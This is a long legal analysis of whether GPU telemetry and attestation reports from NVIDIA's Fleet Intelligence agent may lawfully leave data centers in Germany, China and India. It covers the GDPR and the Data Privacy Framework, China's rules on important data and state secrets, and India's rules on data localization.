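The Fleet Intelligence agent makes a transfer under Chapter V of the GDPR. The GDPR applies to the operator because it runs a data center in Frankfurt. The importer is NVIDIA, and NVIDIA (2025) states in its privacy policy that it is located in California and in most cases needs to store information in the United States. Chapter V covers only the personal fields, so a memory temperature from a server that a company rents can travel in the same stream without meeting the chapter's conditions.

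Hosting the service in Europe doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose NVIDIA ran the portal on servers in Ireland, and a support engineer in Santa Clara opened a page showing Julia Weber's email address. The EDPB treats this remote access as a transfer, even if the engineer only views the page, because the data has become available to a company outside Europe. If Weber herself opens the page on a business trip to Boston, there is no transfer, because she works for the operator and no other organization has received the data.

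A European subsidiary could also run the service without any transfer if nobody outside Europe could see the personal fields. The US government could still order an American parent company to hand the data over, which raises the separate problem of laws against giving information to foreign authorities. The EDPB expects a customer to weigh the risk of such an order before choosing the provider.

People who give their own data directly to a foreign company do not make a transfer either, because they are neither controllers nor processors. The doctoral student who signs up for NVIDIA's alerts with her own email address is probably in this position. An administrator who fills in a contact form at work acts for the operator, so the operator can't use this argument.

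### Adequacy and the Data Privacy Framework

The easiest legal route is an adequacy decision under Article 45. The European Commission can decide that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, and organizations may then send data there without further safeguards. Its July 2023 decision on the United States covers only organizations that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. To join, a company certifies to the US Department of Commerce that it will follow a set of privacy principles, and it must renew the certification every year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks this commitment. The department publishes the authoritative list of participants, which had more than 3,700 entries in November 2026.

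NVIDIA states in its privacy policy that it complies with the Framework's principles, and refers readers to the Commerce Department's list for its certification. The Framework's legal benefits begin only when the department adds a company to that list, so the operator should check that NVIDIA's entry is current and covers this kind of data.

For three administrator contacts, the remaining work is modest. The operator needs a lawful ground for sharing the contacts, which could be its legitimate interest in keeping the GPUs supplied and maintained. It has to tell the three people that NVIDIA receives their details, and record the transfer. The same steps cover the IP addresses they use to log in to the portal, which may be their home IP addresses if they work from home.

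The courts may strike down the Framework, as the CJEU did with two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. It ruled against them because US intelligence agencies could access Europeans' data without adequate limits or remedies. For the current Framework, the United States restricted that access by executive order and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints.

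Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. He argued that the new review court was not independent and that US agencies still collected data in bulk without prior authorization. The General Court upheld the decision on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). It found enough safeguards on how the review court's members are appointed and dismissed, and held that review after the fact was sufficient for bulk collection. Latombe appealed to the CJEU in October 2025. In May 2026, Scott expected a hearing at the end of the year at the earliest (Scott, 2026, *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*). The appeal was still pending on 19 November.

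The General Court judged the Framework as it stood in July 2023, and several things have changed since. In January 2025 the White House dismissed three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is supposed to review the arrangement. According to *Third Time's the Charm* (Satish, 2026), this left the board without a quorum and disrupted its annual review. This year the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The Commission's decision refers explicitly to the FTC's independence, so in July the EDPB asked the Commission to review the decision. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb reacted more strongly.

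Officials on both sides disagree with noyb. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the Commission's Louisa Klingvall said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the Framework and leaves the GDPR's other transfer tools untouched. That seems right but incomplete. Max Schrems of noyb is preparing his own case, which may be more dangerous than Latombe's. In 2015, in the first case Schrems won, the CJEU held that a court reviewing an adequacy decision must also consider what has happened since the decision was adopted.

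### Standard contractual clauses

If the Framework fails, or NVIDIA's certification lapses, the operator can fall back on standard contractual clauses under Article 46. The Commission has written these contract terms in advance, and the parties may not weaken them. The importer promises European-style protection, and the people whose data it holds can enforce most of the promises themselves. The clauses come in four modules, depending on whether each side is a controller or a processor.

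NVIDIA's data processing addendum for cloud services (NVIDIA, 2025) already includes the standard contractual clauses' modules for transfers to a processor from a controller or another processor. The addendum covers personal data in content that the customer uploads, but not the contact details and telemetry that NVIDIA collects. Those fall under a different part of its cloud contract, which refers to the privacy policy, where NVIDIA describes itself as the controller. Under that policy, the clauses apply to transfers to the United States, but no module is named. If NVIDIA uses Frankfurt's data for its own chip audits, the operator should ask for the controller-to-controller module.

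Since the 2020 judgment on Privacy Shield, an exporter that signs the contractual clauses must also assess whether the law of the destination would prevent the importer from complying with them. This transfer impact assessment lists the data, the recipients and the authorities that could demand access. Where the clauses alone fall short, the exporter adds protection such as encryption. For transfers to the United States, the exporter can for now rely largely on the Commission's analysis, because the EDPB accepted in 2023 that the new US safeguards protect data whichever legal mechanism is used for the transfer. An assessment covering three names and email addresses might fill two or three pages.

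The clauses are therefore also a weaker fallback than Klingvall's remark suggests. If the CJEU found the review court inadequate, every assessment that relies on that court would lose its basis. After the 2020 judgment, the Austrian data protection authority held that a website had unlawfully sent visitors' IP addresses and online identifiers to Google in the United States through Google Analytics, even though the parties had signed the clauses. In a second decision, it rejected the argument that low risk could justify such a transfer. The visitors were private individuals reading a website, so their data was more sensitive than a list of work contacts, but the reasoning would also apply to the administrators' home IP addresses.

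The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for unlawful transfers. Individuals can also claim damages. In January 2025, in *Bindl v Commission*, the General Court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose IP address had gone to Meta in the United States when he used a Facebook login on a Commission website. Satish thinks this could open the door to mass claims if the Framework falls. Three administrators are too few for a mass claim, but a cloud company with thousands of individual customers might face one. A shared mailbox avoids the issue for the Frankfurt operator's own staff, provided they also log in through the company's network with shared role accounts.

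### The narrow exceptions in Article 49

Article 49 allows some transfers without an adequacy decision or a safeguard. Regulators read it narrowly, and most of its exceptions fit chip reports badly:

- Explicit consent has to be free, which regulators doubt when an employer asks an employee.
- A transfer may be necessary for a contract with the person concerned, or one made in that person's interest. The contract between the operator and NVIDIA is neither for Weber.
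- An important public interest counts only if EU law or a member state's law recognizes it. American export control does not qualify by itself.
- The operator may send data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.
- As a last resort, a company may rely on its own compelling interests, but only for a transfer that is not repetitive and concerns few people. It must also inform the regulator and the people concerned.

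A continuous stream of telemetry is repetitive, which counts against using the exceptions in Article 49 of the GDPR to send any personal data it contains. Those exceptions matter more when the operator reports directly to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because the EU's adequacy decision doesn't cover the agency. BIS cannot join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which is open only to organizations under the jurisdiction of the FTC or the US Department of Transportation, and it seems very unlikely to sign the EU's standard contractual clauses. So if a manager in Frankfurt signs a sworn statement and sends it to BIS in Washington, the transfer of the manager's name has to rely on Article 49.

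The exception for legal claims probably covers a signed reply if BIS accuses the operator of losing chips. It fits routine quarterly statements much less well. A senior manager's consent would be more convincing than a technician's, but the manager could withdraw it. It would be simpler to have an American-headquartered company make the statement, which the June text of the Chip Security Act allows. An NVIDIA officer in California could sign it using a list of serial numbers from Frankfurt that contains no European's name.

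### Machine data and the free-flow Regulation

The EU's Regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, in force since 2019, prohibits member states from requiring companies to store or process such data on their territory, unless public security justifies the requirement and it is proportionate. Its preamble gives data on the maintenance needs of industrial machines as an example of non-personal data, and most of what Fleet Intelligence collects fits that description. Germany therefore could not order the operator to keep GPU temperatures in Germany unless the order met the public security exception.

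But the Regulation doesn't give operators a right to send the temperatures to California. It defines a localization requirement as one that requires processing in a particular member state or hinders it in another. A German law that let data go anywhere in the EU but not to the United States would fall outside that definition, though it might conflict with trade agreements or other EU law. The Regulation doesn't restrict exports outside the EU either, so operators need no permission for them unless another law restricts them. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would repeal the Regulation and move its ban on national localization rules into the Data Act.

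Many reports mix personal and non-personal data. The GDPR covers only the personal part if the operator can separate the two, but it covers the whole set if they are inextricably linked. A host name is easy to separate from a power reading. On the student's rented server, though, the power reading is itself personal data for the operator, so it has no personal part to remove.

### The Data Act's rule on product data

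The Data Act is an EU regulation on data from connected products, such as cars, tractors and factory machines. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and, according to National Law Review's *Action Required for Manufacturers of Connected Devices* (2025), shifts control of the data to the user. The user is whoever owns the product or has a temporary contractual right to use it. According to Mondaq, the data holder is whoever controls access to the data, wherever that company is established. This is often the manufacturer. For Fleet Intelligence, it would be NVIDIA, even if another company built the server around its GPUs.

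Article 4 allows a data holder to use non-personal product data only under a contract with the user, and to pass it to third parties only to fulfil that contract. If the Act covers the Frankfurt GPUs, NVIDIA needs the user's agreement both to collect the telemetry and to give an inventory to BIS. The operator may send its own machines' data anywhere, so the Act restricts only one of the two ways BIS might get the inventory.

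Whether the Act covers the GPUs is a surprisingly hard question. Its definition of a connected product excludes items whose primary function is to store, process or transmit data on behalf of anyone other than the user. The preamble mentions servers and cloud infrastructure that their owners operate entirely on behalf of third parties. The result depends on who uses the machine:

- If a university buys a GPU server for its own research, the university is the user and the server processes the university's data, so the server is a connected product.
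- If the operator runs a chatbot service for the public on its own GPUs, the operator is the user and the GPUs process other people's data. The exclusion fits.
- If a tenant rents a whole server, the tenant has a contractual right to use it and may therefore be the user. The server then processes the user's own data and comes back within the definition.

Data centers in Frankfurt mostly rent out their chips, and the law's text supports two readings of that arrangement. Lawyers who stress the preamble will see an owner working for third parties, while those who stress the definition of a user will see the tenant as the user, much like someone leasing a truck. On the second reading, NVIDIA would need a contract with each tenant, but it normally deals only with the operator.

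At least one manufacturer has not treated its data center equipment as exempt. Dell's *EU Data Act* (2025) lists storage systems and network switches among the company's products within the Act's scope, even though they only store and transmit data. The list reflects a cautious company's approach to compliance and is weak evidence of how a court would rule, but it suggests that NVIDIA would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

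NVIDIA's customers already accept contracts that cover data collection. In the general cloud agreement (NVIDIA, 2025), they acknowledge that NVIDIA may collect metrics, logs and configurations to operate and improve the service and to diagnose faults. The software license (NVIDIA, 2026) adds checks for license compliance, fraud and other malicious activity. Neither lists government audits as a purpose. The cloud agreement does let NVIDIA report activities to authorities when it investigates violations or misuse, but a routine inventory of an honest operator's GPUs is not such an investigation. The safe course is to add a clause covering government audits, perhaps in terms specific to Fleet Intelligence.

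Neoclouds that want chips will sign such a clause, but under the Data Act, unfair terms on data use that one company unilaterally imposes on another do not bind the weaker party. The Act presumes a term is unfair if it lets the stronger party use commercially sensitive data in a way that seriously harms the weaker one. A clause that lets NVIDIA send BIS a list of serial numbers would probably pass this test, but one that lets it send months of utilization data might not. This rule covers data contracts between companies in general, so it applies even if GPU servers are not connected products.

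### Cloud sovereignty rules

European governments worry about depending on American cloud companies, and their proposals to reduce that dependence are the closest the EU has come to requiring telemetry to stay in the EU. None of them binds the Frankfurt site so far. The EU has been working on a cloud security certification scheme since 2019. Earlier drafts required providers at the highest level to be immune from non-EU law, but a 2024 draft dropped that requirement, and the EU has still not adopted the scheme.

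France's national certificate, SecNumCloud, goes further. Certified providers must keep customer data in the EU, along with technical data such as infrastructure logs and administrators' identities. An agent that streams such data to an American portal would be hard to include in a certified service. The certificate is voluntary for most companies, but the French state requires comparable protection for its own sensitive data in commercial clouds.

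On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would make sovereignty part of public purchasing across the EU. Public bodies would assess how much protection a service needs and buy from a provider that meets one of four assurance levels. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* (2026) describes the two lower levels in detail, and Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) covers all four. The proposal does not target chip telemetry, so the last column of the table is inferred from its requirements.

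| Level | Main requirements | An agent that reports to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU | probably acceptable, if telemetry is not customer data |
| 2 | also all staff and assets that operate the service in the EU; providers under foreign control must prevent foreign access to customer data and avoid exposure to foreign trade controls | doubtful, especially if the operator's parent company is outside the EU |
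| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship criteria for staff | doubtful, because an American company would hold operating data |
| 4 | full control of the software supply chain, with no interference from a third country | very hard to reconcile |

The level 2 wording on trade controls is the most awkward for chip reporting, because an agent that a cloud company must run so that the US government can audit its GPUs looks like exposure to a foreign trade-control regime. But removing the agent would not change the fact that the company bought its GPUs under American export rules. Read strictly, the requirement would cause problems for foreign-controlled providers that use American AI chips, whether or not the chips report anything.

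The proposal's practical reach is smaller than the table may suggest. The Commission assumes that about 70% of public-sector workloads would need only level 1, and that 1% of public services would need level 4. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the design is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce reliance on foreign providers. Private customers could still buy from any provider, although the Commission could extend the risk assessments to companies in certain sectors. The Frankfurt operator could legally run an American agent, but it would lose government contracts by doing so.

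The proposal may also change, because Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) records complaints, mostly from outside the EU, that the proposal discriminates against foreign providers. Adoption is unlikely before late 2027. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act with this year's defense package, the Commerce Secretary's deadline for addressing foreign data laws would fall around September 2027, probably before the EU has adopted its own rules.

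## China's rules on important data, state secrets and data exports

A list of GPU serial numbers can leave Germany fairly freely because it describes machines, not people. China has a personal information law too, but it also restricts exports of "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or the public interest. A chip count or a firmware version can be important data even though it doesn't relate to any person.

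### How the Data Security Law grades data

The Data Security Law has applied since September 2021. Under Article 21 (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2021), the state grades data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm that would follow if someone leaked, altered or misused it. The highest grade is core data, which concerns matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy, followed by important data. The rest is general data, which companies may usually send abroad without seeking approval, unless it contains personal information.

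A national coordination body works with the ministries on catalogs of important data, and each ministry and region draws up its own, more specific catalog. A company that rents out GPUs would deal mostly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecommunications, and with the Shanghai authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, coordinates the system and decides on exports.

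The grading rule is in a national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, in force since October 2024. The letters "GB/T" mark a standard as recommended rather than mandatory, but companies and regulators have no better reference. CISTEC's *中国の推奨性国家標準《データ安全技術―データの分類と等級区分の規則》と重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024), from a Japanese center that advises exporters on trade controls, translates the rule, which works like a grid:

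| A leak would harm | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | Ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| national security | core | core | important |
| the economy, social order or the public interest | core | important | general |
| only an organization or individuals | general | general | general |

The classification of GPU data depends almost entirely on which interest a leak would harm. Suppose someone leaks the serial numbers of the 1,024 GPUs in Shanghai. If a competitor learns the size of the operator's fleet and nobody else is affected, the list is general data, however much money the operator loses. The list is also general data if the leak does ordinary harm to the economy, but it is important data if the leak does ordinary harm to national security. Chinese officials can readily cite American export controls to argue that the leak would harm national security.

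### Which criteria fit a GPU cluster

An appendix to the standard lists 18 factors for recognizing important data, and one of them can be enough. According to CISTEC, a separate standard for this purpose went through three public drafts in 2022 and never appeared. Several of the factors could apply to a GPU cluster:

- Factor (g) covers the configuration, topology, maintenance records and audit logs of critical information infrastructure, along with its core hardware and software inventory, if an attacker could use them.
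- Factor (h) covers sensitive customer lists, such as those of government and military bodies, and purchases that nobody has made public.
- Factor (l) covers data on the deployment, use and repair of special equipment that could help a foreign country impose discriminatory restrictions on China.
- Factor (q) is a catch-all for data that may affect security in a long list of fields, one of which is artificial intelligence.

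Factor (l) closely fits the inventory report. The report gives the US government the location of H200s and whether they still work, and its purpose is to enforce restrictions that the Chinese government regards as discriminatory. But the appendix does not define "special equipment", and the same factor begins with overseas energy supplies and sea lanes, so the operator can argue that its drafters may not have had rented servers in mind. The operator can also point out that honest reporting preserves the American license and, with it, the supply of spare parts and software. An official's decision would probably depend on the state of relations with the United States at the time.

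### The exemption for data that nobody has named

If companies had to apply criteria this broad on their own, almost any industrial data would count as important. The CAC addressed this in March 2024 with its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated in Hao 2024). Under Article 2, a company does not have to seek an assessment for data unless a ministry or region has told the company, or announced publicly, that the data is important.

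The Network Data Security Management Regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2025, contain the same exemption. They carry more weight because the State Council, China's cabinet, issued them. Both texts still require companies to identify and declare important data, so an operator that has good reason to think its telemetry is important can't just wait for regulators to notify it.

Shanghai's negative list is the first place to check whether regulators have named GPU data. The 2024 provisions allow free trade zones to draw up these lists, which set out the data that still needs an assessment or a similar procedure. In April 2026 Shanghai extended its list from the free trade zone to the whole city. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Q&A* (2026) gives the list's four sectors as finance, shipping, trade and commerce, and meteorology.

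The exemption for data left off a negative list applies only to companies in a sector the list covers. A hotel chain in Shanghai can therefore send unlisted data abroad, but a GPU cloud must follow the national rules because no list covers its sector. Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones* confirms that the ordinary procedures still apply wherever no negative list does.

Shanghai also allows companies to refer to lists from elsewhere. The closest is Beijing's, whose section on artificial intelligence covers only training data in the form of text, sound and images. Other sections of Beijing Municipal Government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* do deal with machine data, and treat these items as important:

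- data on the health of civil aircraft, including maintenance records and sensor faults;
- the locations, status and running times of electric car chargers, once they make up a certain share of a region's network;
- operating system updates and remote-control ports of important systems, in the medical device industry;
- customs records of leading companies in fields such as chip making and AI, if one firm handles a quarter of a company's records or more than 1,000 declarations in a year.

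The first item would describe much of full telemetry if it referred to GPUs instead of aircraft. None of these entries binds a GPU operator, but they show that Chinese regulators are willing to treat ordinary maintenance data as a security matter in the industries they have covered so far.

Shanghai's reference table for recognizing important data is less prominent but more awkward for the operator. It accompanies the Shanghai Municipal Government's *数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, the management rules for the city's list. By China Briefing's count, the table has 13 categories and 40 subcategories, and it covers far more than the four listed sectors. Its examples include performance figures and maintenance data from important network facilities and information systems, supply-chain data that touches on national security, records that track military or government customers, and the share of important electronic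 components that China makes itself. An inventory of 1,024 American GPUs reveals a little about that share.

The table probably does not count as publishing GPU data as important. It presents its entries as examples and gives precedence to a ministry's own criteria where these exist. Its purpose is probably to help companies decide what to declare, in which case the exemption holds until an authority confirms the declaration. A cautious lawyer would still note that the table is an official public document and that a large cluster might be an "important" information system, a term the table does not define.

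China's data-export rules may become clearer. According to MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026), the government plans national standards for important data in telecommunications and other industries, and will let zones and pilot cities write negative lists that specify individual data fields. Such a list could allow the export of GPU model and driver version but restrict utilization data. It could also name chip inventories, which would end the exemption.

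### What a security assessment involves

An operator must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before exporting important data. The operator first assesses the risks itself, signs a contract with the foreign recipient, and applies through the CAC's Shanghai office. The national CAC then considers why the data needs to be exported, how much there is, how sensitive it is, and how the destination country's law might affect it. Under its 2022 rules, the CAC has 45 working days after accepting an application to complete the assessment, and may take longer in complicated cases.

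Most applications to export important data succeed. In April 2025 the CAC announced that it had completed 298 assessments, 44 of which involved important data, and that it had refused seven of those 44. It cleared 325 of the 509 data items in the 44 assessments, so a successful applicant may still be barred from exporting some of its data. These figures are a poor guide to how the CAC would treat an application to send chip inventories to a foreign export control office, which would be an unusual request.

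Clearance lasts three years. Hunton's *China Publishes Official Q&A on Administrative Policies for Cross-Border Data Transfers* summarizes the CAC's July 2026 conditions for extending it by another three. The purpose, scope and recipient must stay the same, and the expected volume of important data may not grow by more than 20%. An operator cleared to send maintenance data to NVIDIA could hardly rely on that clearance once NVIDIA used the same data for BIS audits, because the purpose would have changed, and arguably the recipient too.

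Under measures in force since 20 August 2026, companies that handle important data must also carry out a full risk assessment every year and submit the report within 20 working days of completing it. National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026) notes that the CAC, the police and the state security authorities share these reports. Police powers to check compliance have also grown. Hunton's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026) reports that rules in force since October let the police test a company's network remotely, including by trying to break in, after three days' notice.

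An operator that exports important data without an assessment risks a fine of at least 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a suspension of its business or the loss of its license. The authorities can also fine the responsible managers up to 1 million yuan each. Article 24 of the Data Security Law also lets the state review any data activity that may affect national security, and nobody can appeal the result. A company that correctly classes its telemetry as general data could still face such a review.

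### Three versions of the Shanghai site

Whether GPU data counts as important data depends a good deal on who runs the cluster and who rents it. In the first of three cases, the operator runs an ordinary private cloud for game studios and car-parts makers. In the second, a regulator has designated it an operator of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously endanger national security or public life. In the third, its tenants include a government or military body. The grades in the table are inferences from the standard and the lists, since no Chinese authority has published a ruling on GPU data.

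| Data | Private cloud | Critical infrastructure operator | Government or military tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | general | possibly important, as part of an asset inventory | possibly important or secret |
| Location | general | possibly important | probably important, if it shows where the tenant computes |
| Utilization | general at this scale | probably important | probably important, possibly secret |
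| Firmware state | general, though sensitive | probably important | probably important, possibly secret |

For a private cloud, the scale of the computing matters more than the content of the data. Commercial data centers often publish their addresses on their websites, and the workload of 1,024 GPUs reveals little about China's AI industry. If the operator ran a tenth of Shanghai's AI computing, the same measurements would show how busy the city's AI companies were, and the Beijing entry on car chargers would be a worrying precedent. An American database that combined inventories from many Chinese operators would raise a similar problem. Each inventory may be general data when it leaves its site, but under the standard, graders should also consider what data reveals in combination.

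Firmware data is sensitive at any scale because it helps attackers. Anyone who holds the attestation evidence can match its fingerprints to NVIDIA's published values and learn which firmware version a GPU runs. If that version has a known flaw, the evidence shows which machines are vulnerable. A leak from a game studio's server would mainly hurt the studio and the operator, but the same data from a system that controls a power grid fits factor (g) almost word for word.

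The regulator of each sector decides which operators are critical infrastructure and must notify them. A site with 1,024 GPUs would probably not qualify on its own. Under the Cybersecurity Law, critical operators must store personal information and important data in China, and need an official assessment before sending any of it abroad. An operator without this status could still face trouble if it rents GPUs to a bank or grid company that has it, since reports on those machines would describe part of the customer's systems.

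American rules already bar the Chinese military from using these chips, so an operator that truthfully reported a military tenant to BIS would lose its license, and a Chinese prosecutor might treat the same report as a leak. Reporting a civilian ministry is also sensitive, because a record of its name next to eight serial numbers is an entry on a list of government customers, which factor (h) and the Shanghai table both cover.

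Anything that connects a chip to a customer is therefore the easiest part of the report to remove. A plain line such as "1234567890213, verified, Shanghai" avoids factor (h) and most of factor (g), though not factor (l). Totals and proofs would remove more, but how China classifies derived data is a separate problem. Even with fields removed, Article 36 of the Data Security Law still restricts handing data of any grade to foreign law enforcement bodies.

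### Why three administrator contacts need no approval

The PIPL provides three routes for sending personal information abroad: a CAC security assessment, a standard contract that the company files with the CAC, or certification by an approved body. The certification route has been fully available since January 2026. The 2024 provisions set the thresholds, counting the people whose information a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year:

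| Who sends what | Route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary company, non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people | none of the three |
| Ordinary company, non-sensitive information on 100,000 to 1 million people | standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary company, sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary company, non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | CAC assessment |
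| Critical infrastructure operator, personal information on any number of people | CAC assessment |

Transfers that are necessary for a contract with the person, for managing staff across borders or for an emergency need none of the three and don't count toward the totals.

Three administrators in Shanghai with work email addresses are far below the 100,000-person threshold. The agent can send the same three names every day of the year without raising the count, because the total is the number of people, not messages. If a regulator designated the site as critical infrastructure, sending the same three addresses would require a CAC assessment, since the exemption for small numbers excludes critical operators. The exception for staff management would not apply, because NVIDIA isn't the administrators' employer.

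A tenant's utilization trace is riskier to export than an email address because it could reveal sensitive information, which under Chinese law includes religious belief and a person's movements. If an official decided that one student's trace revealed her religion, the operator would need a standard contract or certification even if hers were the only data it exported, because the lighter rules for exports covering few people do not apply to sensitive information.

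An operator below the thresholds must still inform the administrators of who will receive their details and why, normally obtain their separate consent, and assess the effect on their privacy. Mondaq's *China Cross-border Data Transfer* reports that companies handling data on fewer than 100,000 people have had simpler forms for this since 1 September 2026. Regulators have enforced the basic duties, penalizing Dior's Shanghai company in September 2025 for sending customer data to Paris without a valid route, proper notice, separate consent or encryption. Giving a shared mailbox instead of administrators' personal details would again avoid this paperwork.

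### State secrets, intelligence and espionage

The exemption for data that no authority has designated as important frees a company from applying for a security assessment, but it does not protect the company under the State Secrets Law or the Counter-Espionage Law. Those laws use much vaguer categories, and their penalties include prison.

State secrets are matters of national security and interest that only a limited group of people may know for a limited time. The authorities classify them as top secret, highly secret or confidential. The State Secrets Law, last revised in 2024, covers fields from defense and diplomacy to economic development and science and technology, as well as other matters that the secrecy authorities decide on. A private cloud's GPU list is not a state secret unless an authority has classified it. But facts about a government tenant, such as the size or location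 of its computing, may be classified, and the operator may not send classified facts to anyone over an ordinary internet connection.

Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally provides state secrets or "intelligence" to a foreign organization, usually with five to ten years in prison and in the worst cases with life. The Supreme People's Court has interpreted intelligence as matters of national security and interest that are not yet public or should not become public. A document can qualify without a classification stamp, so an operator can't protect itself by checking for one.

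China's state secrets law can cover commercial data about industrial sites, as the case of Xue Feng shows. Xue, an American geologist born in China, arranged the sale of a database of Chinese oil wells, including their coordinates, to the American consultancy IHS. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison. His defenders say the authorities classified the database only after the sale. Oil reserves matter more to a state than rented servers, but a database of chip attestations would also list valuable equipment with its location and go to an American recipient.

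The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, further broadened the definition of espionage to include illegally providing a foreign organization with "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. The recipient does not have to be a spy agency, so sending the data to NVIDIA rather than to BIS does not avoid the law. For conduct that falls short of a crime, state security officers can detain a person for up to 15 days and impose fines. They can also stop people from leaving the country, which matters to an operator whose engineers travel between Shanghai and Singapore.

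Chinese data centers have sent fault reports to foreign manufacturers for decades, and there is no well-known espionage case about server telemetry, so sending a GPU temperature to a maintenance desk is unlikely to lead to an arrest. Attestation is more dangerous because it combines a complete inventory, an American enforcement agency as the eventual reader, and a purpose that Beijing opposes. Because these provisions include the word "illegally", a passed CAC assessment would make a prosecution hard to justify. Without one, a lawyer could call a prosecution improbable but could not rule it out. Even a small risk of prison will make local staff refuse to install an attestation agent, whereas the risk of a fine would not.

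### The 2025 summons of NVIDIA

The Chinese government has already reacted to the idea of chips that report their location. On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a weaker GPU that the company designed for the Chinese market. The CAC's statement, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL. It claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown, and it ordered the company to explain the "backdoor security risks". Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the summons to calls by American lawmakers for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. NVIDIA told the Associated Press that its chips have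 no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (Fortune, 2025).

The summons was not a finding, and the CAC published no technical evidence. It also had reasons besides security, since Washington had agreed only two weeks earlier to let H20 sales resume and Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, the regulator invoked the data laws against a feature when no one had shown that it existed or that any measurement had left China.

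Fleet Intelligence differs from what the CAC alleged because its agent only reads data and cannot shut down a GPU. But NVIDIA now openly ties Fleet Intelligence to US government audits, so a manager who enrolled the Shanghai site now could foresee that the CAC might ask about it.

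## Local storage rules in India and the Gulf states

In China, the legal risk of sending a chip report abroad depends mainly on what the data reveals about the country. India and the Gulf states have no general category like China's "important data," and they let ordinary companies send most machine data abroad. But they are much stricter about data that belongs to banks and government bodies. Whether a report from a GPU in Mumbai or Riyadh can legally be sent abroad therefore depends on who rents the GPU.

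### Three rules that people call localization

Lawyers and journalists use "localization" for three different duties:

- A local-copy rule requires a company to keep the data in the country, but lets it send copies abroad.
- A local-only rule requires a company to store the data in the country and nowhere else.
- An approval rule lets the data leave once an official has agreed.

A rule that requires the operator to keep a copy of its data in the country costs almost nothing to follow. Full telemetry from one site is about 8 billion readings in 180 days, or 800 gigabytes at 100 bytes each, which fits on one ordinary disk. A rule that forbids the same readings from leaving the country would stop the Fleet Intelligence agent, which exists to send them to NVIDIA.

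India uses all three kinds of rule, but only for particular data. Tampi (2026) explains in *Data localisation is not a binary question* that companies outside finance may store ordinary personal and business data abroad unless a specific statute, a sector's regulator or a contract forbids it. The rules therefore depend on the customer. Suppose that a start-up training a speech model, a bank screening card payments for fraud, and a ministry sorting benefit applications each rent 16 servers (128 GPUs) in Mumbai, and three similar customers do the same in Riyadh.

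### India's data protection act and the foreign-state clause

Section 16 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) lets the central government restrict transfers of personal data to countries it names. Transfers to all other countries are allowed by default, and the Act requires no contract clauses, impact assessments or list of approved countries. Any stricter Indian law on transfers still applies under the second part of the section, reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 16 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023). If the government named the United States, an operator could no longer send NVIDIA the email addresses of its Mumbai administrators, but it could still send serial numbers.

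Rule 15 of the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), issued by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), is more relevant to chip reporting. It allows transfers of personal data abroad only if the exporter meets whatever requirements the government sets, "by general or special order", for making the data available to a foreign state, its agencies, or any person or entity under its control.

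BIS is an agency of a foreign state, so an order under rule 15 could require the operator to notify the Indian government, or ask its permission, before sending BIS anything that contains a name. NVIDIA is a private company and not under state control in the usual sense, but a lawyer could argue that sending it names for a government audit makes them available to a foreign state indirectly. The rule's clause on foreign states covers only personal data, so it applies to the name of a manager who signs a sworn statement but not to a line such as "1234567890213, verified, Mumbai".

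Rule 13(4) is a local-only rule for "significant data fiduciaries", which are controllers that the government designates because of the volume or sensitivity of their data or the risk to the state. They must keep in India whatever personal data the government specifies on a committee's advice, together with "the traffic data pertaining to its flow". Traffic data shows which machine sent how much data to which other machine, and when. If the government designated the bank and specified card records, logs of the connections that carried those records to the GPU servers would have to stay in India. GPU temperatures would not, since they don't record the movement of personal data.

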